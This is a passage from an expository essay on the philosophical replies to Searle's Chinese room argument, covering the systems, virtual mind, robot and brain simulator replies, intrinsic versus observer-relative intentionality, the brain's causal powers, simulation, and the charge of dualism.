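This is a better objection than the one about bits of paper. But to support it, Searle again asked readers to imagine the man memorising everything, and inferred that the system can't understand because the man contains all of it and doesn't understand. His critics had already rejected that inference. His challenge to Dennett still stands, though, because calling the system large, or putting it at a higher level, doesn't explain how its symbols come to mean anything.

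### Two defences of Searle

Harnad thinks the memorising answer is decisive. Normally nobody can check directly whether another being has a mind. But if computationalism is true, anyone who runs the right program for a mental state should be in that state, and can check whether they are. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". Searle runs the program for understanding Chinese and finds that he still doesn't understand Chinese.

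Harnad dismisses the idea of a second mind in Searle's head as ad hoc speculation, of a kind that could save even creationism, but admits that such speculation shows Searle's argument is not a proof. He also says the argument works only if understanding is conscious, since Searle couldn't check whether he understood Chinese unconsciously. But Harnad argues that unconscious mental states make sense only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and that they should be brief. We may say that someone knows a phone number if their fingers can dial it when they can't recall it, but someone who exchanged letters for a lifetime without knowing what any of them meant would be more like a sleepwalker.

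Searle can test whether a program produces understanding by running it himself only if he would share any mental state it produced. Computationalists have a principled reason to doubt that he would, because one computer can run two programs that have no access to each other's data. They would expect a program run in Searle's head to be separate from his own beliefs in the same way, so they aren't inventing the separation just to escape his argument. Searle's reply that the man could memorise the whole system therefore fails to refute strong AI. But the separation isn't evidence that a second mind exists, and supporters of strong AI still have to show that the program would understand.

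The physicist Roger Penrose defended Searle in 2002 using a version of the argument in which the room is the size of India and the country's people do the processing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found it very implausible that their work would produce a "disembodied" understanding that did not affect anyone's own consciousness.

The philosopher David Cole had already given a reason to distrust this reaction. In 1984 he imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious of what it was doing. The neurons would find it implausible that their squirts of chemicals added up to someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. So the people of India might not be good judges of what they were producing together, though it doesn't follow that they would be producing a mind.

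### The virtual mind

Some later critics think it was a mistake to say the whole system understands. They propose that running the program could create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the virtual mind reply and compares the new mind to a character in a video game. One console can run both a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console can't be both clever and stupid, so neither character is identical with it.

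Cole developed this argument in the 1990s. He pointed out that Searle says little about the conversation. A program that could pass a demanding Turing test would have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers would not be about Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions would not influence them. Cole also imagined a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, has different memories in each language, and in each denies knowing the other. If there is any understanding here, it seems to belong to two people other than Searle.

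Cole's argument shows only who would understand Chinese if running the program created understanding. Video games don't support that assumption, because a hungry character in a game isn't really hungry. But the argument does show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is compatible with the claim that running the program creates something that understands it. Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at once, and David Chalmers later described the room as two mental systems in the same physical space.

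According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, two of the original commentaries, by Marvin Minsky and by Sloman and Croucher, suggested a virtual mind reply. This is broadly right, but neither commentary distinguished the new mind from the whole system, and both added conditions.

Minsky supposed that if the man memorised the program, the "Chinese rule computer" and its host would have separate experiences, perhaps on different time scales. But he presented them as two parts of a split mind, and thought that ordinary minds are also collections of parts that often misinterpret one another. He also thought that the most essential aspects of understanding come from interactions among such parts, whereas the man's Chinese has no contact with the rest of his knowledge.

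Sloman and Croucher came closer to the later reply. They wrote that if Searle faithfully carried out the right programs, mental processes would occur in him without his knowing what they were. If the programs used information about his surroundings, this "passenger" might even learn about Searle by watching his behavior.

But they didn't think the programs in the Chinese room were the right ones, and they agreed with Searle that there is no understanding in his example. They held that understanding a sentence requires connections to beliefs, motives, perceptions and decisions. If someone passed the man a note in Chinese saying that his house was on fire, he would process the symbols correctly and stay where he was. They said that no existing AI program understood anything either, for the same reason. They thought a much larger program could understand if it had motives of its own that developed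 through long experience.

Searle answered that he could repeat the thought experiment with Sloman and Croucher's larger program and still not understand Chinese. That is true, but they had predicted it. They expected him to know nothing about the passenger's thoughts, just as he couldn't recognise another person's thoughts in a detailed description of that person's brain chemistry.

### The person who wrote the rules

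Schank instead attributed the understanding to the person who wrote the rules. He agreed that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and he said that neither a computer's hardware nor the brain's understands anything. Schank called the rule writer "a linguist worth hiring", since anyone who could write rules for answering every question in Chinese would have to know a great deal about how the language works.

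Searle agreed that writing such a program would be a great achievement, but he was asking whether running it is enough for understanding. Schank's answer also doesn't identify anyone who understands a particular story, since the room could answer questions about a story the linguist has never read, even after the linguist's death.

The answer helps even less with today's language models, because nobody writes their rules by hand. The engineers who set up the training don't need to know any Chinese. The people who wrote the training texts understood what they wrote, but they didn't write the rules.

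### Do thermostats have beliefs?

In 1979 McCarthy wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle thought that if this were true, strong AI would fail as a science of the mind, because such a science has to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. He asked readers to think hard about what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He gave no further argument, and said that any theory that denies the difference between people and thermostats is false.

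McCarthy answered that he didn't think all machines have beliefs. He would ascribe beliefs to a machine only when that was the best way to express what someone knows about it. In his example, an adult teaching a child about the heating can say that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child can predict what will happen because they already know what it is to be fooled. McCarthy also thought a formal theory of belief should include very simple cases, just as the number system includes 0 and 1, although nobody would need numbers just to deal with empty sets and sets with one member.

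In his response to the commentaries, Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality from observer-relative ascriptions of intentionality. Someone who is hungry or believes that it is raining has intrinsic intentionality, because these are real mental states. The German sentence "Es regnet" has no mental states, and it means that it is raining only because people use it to say so. Searle thought that talk of a thermostat's beliefs was similar, because people build thermostats for their own purposes and describe them in terms borrowed from their own minds.

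The distinction answers McCarthy's example well. The adult's way of talking to the child is useful, but it doesn't show that the thermostat has beliefs in the sense that the child does. Minsky joked about a future science in which thermostats score 0.52 on a scale of belief and the best human score is 67.9. Searle replied that even if a future science put people and thermostats on one scale, only people would have beliefs in the present sense of the word.

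Searle went too far when he added that all functions are observer-relative and that functionalism is therefore a mistake. A thermostat has the purpose of keeping a house warm only because people want warm houses. But functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, which don't depend on anyone's purposes or descriptions.

The distinction also doesn't settle whether the Chinese system understands. Searle says its intentionality is only observer-relative, like the thermostat's. His opponents can accept the distinction and still say the right program would give a system intrinsic intentionality. Searle needs a separate argument to show that no program could do this.

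## Would a robot body, a simulated brain or a different material change the answer?

Supporters of the systems reply keep the room as it is and argue about who or what understands. Other researchers told Searle that he had imagined the wrong machine, and proposed giving the computer a body, making its program simulate a brain, or doing both. Some predicted that future machines would have whatever he thought was missing.

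### A computer with a body

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera to see and limbs to act, so that it could walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. They said this robot, unlike SAM, would really understand. The idea is plausible because most people know what a hamburger is from having seen, made or eaten one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett, Fodor, Harnad and Rey among those who have endorsed a version of this robot reply.

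Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply has already given up strong AI as he defined it, because they now require causal relations with the outside world as well as a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors in the arms and legs. He doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes by the rules. He concludes that he has none of the relevant mental states, and that the robot has no mental states at all and moves only as its wiring and program dictate.

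The man's ignorance is no better evidence about the robot than about the room, because he is still only one part of a larger system. Supporters of strong AI can agree that the robot moves because of its wiring and program, since they think the right program would also give it a mind.

In his commentary, Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough for intentionality. But he thought a machine's symbols could have meaning if they had the right kind of causal connection to things in the world. In his view, Searle had shown only that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind.

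Searle replied that causal connections would not help. Even if egg foo yung caused a certain symbol to appear in the room, the man would have no way of knowing this, so the symbol would still be a meaningless shape to him. Searle also argued that the content of a mental state depends on what happens inside the brain. When he sees a tree, light from it sets off a series of neural events that ends in a visual experience. If something else set off the same events with no tree there, he would be hallucinating, but he would still have the same experience of a tree. He added that a brain in a vat could have all his present mental states, though most of its beliefs would be false.

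The hallucination shows that someone can have an experience of a tree when no tree is present. It doesn't show that someone could think about trees if neither they nor anyone they had learned from had ever come across one. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. If the liquid in the lakes of a distant planet looked like water but was chemically different, people there who said "water" would be talking about that liquid, even if their brains were like ours in every relevant way.

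A body could help to settle *which* meaning a computer's symbols have, as Pylyshyn's commentary helps to explain. When a computer only processes symbols, people can interpret its internal states in many ways, for example as numbers, letters or words. If it has sensors and moves freely around the world, far fewer interpretations will fit what it does. Searle would still ask whether the symbols mean anything to the machine, and Pylyshyn suspected that people's intuitions about this might differ too much for them to ever agree.

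Dennett asked whether Searle would understand Chinese after all if the robot were his own body. Searle answered that Dennett had not described the case fully enough. If one of the rules told Searle to pass the salt whenever someone held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant. By attaching a meaning to a symbol, he would be starting to learn Chinese. If the case were described so that he had no chance of doing this, he would learn no Chinese, even though the body was his own.

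This answer preserves Searle's claim about programs but also gives some support to the robot reply. He learns the sign because he can see it, see the salt and act on both, the kind of contact with the world that the Yale researchers wanted for their robot. But he already knows what salt is and what it is to ask for something. The Yale researchers would have to explain how a robot starting without such knowledge could come to understand anything, as infants presumably do.

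### A program that copies a brain

Researchers at Berkeley and M.I.T. proposed a program that, instead of using scripts, simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a native Chinese speaker reading stories and answering questions about them. They asked how anyone could deny that this machine understands without also denying that the Chinese speaker does.

Searle finds this an odd reply for supporters of strong AI, because the appeal of their view was that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the rule book and paper with a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When the man receives Chinese symbols, he looks up in an English program which valves to open and close. After he has turned the right valves, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man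 nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone suggests that the two together do, Searle answers that the man could memorise the structure of the pipes and carry out all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

Searle argues that the program simulates "the wrong things about the brain" because it copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the causal properties that enable a brain to produce mental states.

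Ned Block had described a similar case in 1978, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts. Everyone in China gets a list of phone numbers and calls them whenever their own phone rings, so that the calls follow the same pattern as the neurons of someone in pain. Block doubted that the population as a whole would then be in pain. The encyclopedia also describes a much older argument that causes trouble for Searle. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around in it as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception, so Leibniz concluded that no mechanism could explain perception. Searle can't accept that, since he thinks the brain is a mechanism that produces minds. We wouldn't find understanding by looking at neurons either, so our failure to find it in the pipes is weak evidence that there is none.

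John Haugeland's commentary contained an objection that Searle called "genuinely original". In Haugeland's thought experiment, a thin coating on a Chinese woman's neurons stops them from firing, but a tiny, very fast demon stimulates each neuron as if the others had fired normally. She still understands Chinese. Haugeland concluded that her neurons no longer have the right causal powers, and that the demon, who has those powers, understands only English.

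Searle accepted everything except the conclusion about the neurons, which he said still have the right causal powers and just need some help from the demon. He added that if someone has to wake him in the morning, that doesn't mean his brain lacks the capacity for consciousness. More generally, he argued that a simulation will reproduce the effects if it works at a low enough level to reproduce the causes "and not merely describe them".

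This principle is sensible but hard to apply without knowing which causes matter. Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's brain cells, one by one, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. He thought that, on Searle's view, the person would probably keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. But Searle's principle doesn't require that result. If neurons contribute to understanding only through the signals they send one another, the chips reproduce the causes and the person still understands. If something else in the neurons' chemistry matters, the chips may leave it out. Searle didn't know which is true, so he couldn't rule out an artificial brain of this kind.

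### Both together, and machines nobody has built

Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford combined the earlier proposals into a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull, a program that simulates every synapse of a human brain, and behaviour indistinguishable from a person's. They asked us to judge the robot as a whole. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to this robot, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would do so because of how it looked and behaved, and that the simulated synapses would make no difference. If we then learned that a man inside was producing all the behaviour by shuffling symbols he couldn't read, Searle thought we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

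Searle contrasts the robot with apes, monkeys and dogs. He says we attribute mental states to these animals because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. John Marshall replied that looking like us is weak evidence of a mind. He noted that the seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne thought animals had no knowledge of the sounds they heard, and that sounds moved them as weights move a clock.

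Rachlin objected that Searle would attribute thought to the robot only until he found out how it worked. By that reasoning, Rachlin argued, we might as well stop attributing thought to people if scientists discovered all the functional properties of the human brain. Searle can answer that each of us knows from our own case that having a brain is compatible with having a mind. But he still needs the Chinese room argument to show that running a program is not enough for a mind, as he did when answering the other minds reply.

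The many mansions reply, from Berkeley, is that Searle considers only the computers of his day. On this view, engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires, and those devices will be artificial intelligence. Searle objects only that this trivializes strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. His target is the more precise claim that mental processes *are* computations on formal symbols, and he is right that the reply doesn't defend it. But because he otherwise accepts the reply, his argument gives no reason to think that artificial minds are impossible.

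### What the brain is supposed to have

Searle's abstract sets out his own view in five propositions.

| Proposition | Searle's grounds for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Causal features of the brain produce intentionality in humans and animals. | He takes this to be an empirical fact. |
| 2. Running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. | The Chinese room is meant to establish this. |
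| 3. The brain does not produce intentionality just by running a program. | This follows from 1 and 2. |
| 4. Anything that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. | He calls this a trivial consequence of 1. |
| 5. Designing programs would not be enough to create intentionality artificially. The makers would have to match the brain's causal powers. | He derives this from 2 and 4. |

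Proposition 4 is trivial only if "causal powers equal to the brain's" means the power to produce intentionality. An electric motor can move a car as well as a petrol engine can, so in that respect it has equal causal powers, though it burns no fuel. If Searle meant that a thinking machine must work in the same way as a brain, proposition 4 would not follow from proposition 1, which says that certain brain processes are enough for intentionality but leaves open whether other processes could be too.

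Searle usually intends the weaker meaning. He says that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains are made of different stuff, and that whether they do is an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Yet he also dismisses some materials, including water pipes and toilet paper, as "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality. (The toilet paper example comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, who had shown how to build a computer from a roll of it and a pile of small stones.) Most people would agree about toilet paper, but Searle has no theory of which materials are suitable, so he is relying on the sort of intuition that his critics distrust.

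Searle therefore gives several answers to the question "Could a machine think?" A machine could think, because we are machines and we think. A manufactured machine could too, if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and perhaps if it used quite different chemistry. A digital computer could also think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because people fit that description. Searle says no only when asked whether something could think *solely* because it runs the right program.

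Several commentators complained that the causal powers were a mystery. Martin Ringle, a computer scientist at Vassar College, called Searle's position mysticism and considered two things "causal powers" might mean. The phrase might refer to the nervous system's direct connections with the world, as when light strikes the retina. But then a photoelectric cell might do as well as a rod or cone in the eye, and Searle had given no reason why it couldn't. Or it might refer to the ability of neurons to produce felt sensations. Ringle replied that even if only living tissue has produced sensations so far, that doesn't show that nothing else could. People in antiquity could have argued in the same way that only creatures such as birds and insects could fly.

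Rorty, who compared Searle's view to the Catholic doctrine of transubstantiation, worried that no discovery could count as finding these powers. Whenever scientists proposed a new model of how the brain works, Searle could say that they had found only another formal pattern and missed the content. Marshall asked how Searle would recognise a silicon mind without an abstract description of what it had in common with ours. The psychologist E. W. Menzel wondered whether a neurophysiologist could distinguish Searle's brain processes in the room from those of a professor of Chinese.

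Searle admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and said that apparently nobody else did either. But he denied that this weakened his case against strong AI. Whether a given machine has the necessary powers is an empirical question, and he argued only that running a program doesn't guarantee them.

This answers much of the criticism. Ringle was wrong to say that Searle had ruled out every material except living tissue, and we can show that something is not enough to produce an effect without knowing what would be. For example, we know that having the shape of a key is not enough to open a particular lock, even if we have never seen inside the lock. But the answer makes Searle's case depend entirely on the Chinese room. If critics are right that the man's ignorance doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand, Searle can't argue instead that the system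 lacks the brain's causal powers, because he can't say what they are.

### Simulated storms and simulated understanding

Searle also makes a more general argument about simulation. A computer simulation of a big fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm won't drench us, and nobody expects to get milk by simulating lactation. He sees no reason to suppose that a computer simulation of understanding understands anything either.

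Wilensky replied that a simulation can preserve some, though not all, of the properties of what it simulates. A scientist who simulates a storm in the laboratory with a hose preserves its wetness but little else. A simulation that preserves only the logical properties of understanding will therefore literally understand if understanding is essentially a logical or symbolic activity, but not if it is a physical process like digestion.

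Proofs and chess moves are clear examples of the second sort. If a program simulates a mathematician and prints a valid proof, the proof is real, and a simulated chess player makes real chess moves. But these examples concern what thinkers produce, and Searle would say that the program doesn't understand its proof, just as he doesn't understand his Chinese answers. He similarly says that a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means four.

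Searle thinks understanding seems different from rain because people say that brains and computers both process information, whereas storms do not. But he argues that "information processing" is ambiguous. If it means what people do when they think about an arithmetic problem, it already involves intentionality, and computers don't do it. If it means only that an observer can describe something in those terms, it also applies to rainstorms and to his stomach, so the brain's likeness to a computer doesn't show anything about minds.

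Wilensky also argued that a simulation of understanding could fool most people, while a simulation of photosynthesis would not fool anyone into thinking it had made sugar. This argument is weak, because anyone can check for sugar, but we have no direct check for understanding. But his main point is sound. The comparison with storms shows that a simulation need not be the real thing. It persuades us that simulated understanding is not real only if we already think that understanding is more like rain than like a proof. Searle and Wilensky both relied on a view about this, and Wilensky was franker in presenting his as an intuition.

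### Is strong AI a form of dualism?

Many AI workers were shocked by Searle's suggestion that minds might depend on the physical and chemical properties of actual brains. He came to think he should have expected this. If only the program matters, he says, it could run even in a "Cartesian mental substance", the non-physical stuff that Descartes thought minds were made of. Searle concludes that strong AI makes sense only if the mind is separable from the brain, both in concept and in fact. He calls this a form of dualism, though not the traditional kind that claims there are two sorts of substance, and points out that AI researchers often denounced dualism in their own writings.

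The philosopher Grover Maxwell agreed with nearly everything else in Searle's article but restated its charge of dualism more exactly. He said that functionalism and strong AI separate form from content, rather than the mental from the physical, and treat form as all that matters.

Even in this version, "dualism" is a misleading name. A novel can exist on paper or as a recording, and nobody thinks this makes novels non-physical. Functionalists can likewise say that every mind needs some physical system to run on, while denying that it has to be a brain. Searle allows that Martians with different brains might think, so he and his opponents agree that minds could exist in more than one material. They disagree about what a new material would have to share with the brain. According to strong AI, it needs only the same program, while Searle thinks it needs the brain's power to produce a mind,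 which nobody has yet explained.
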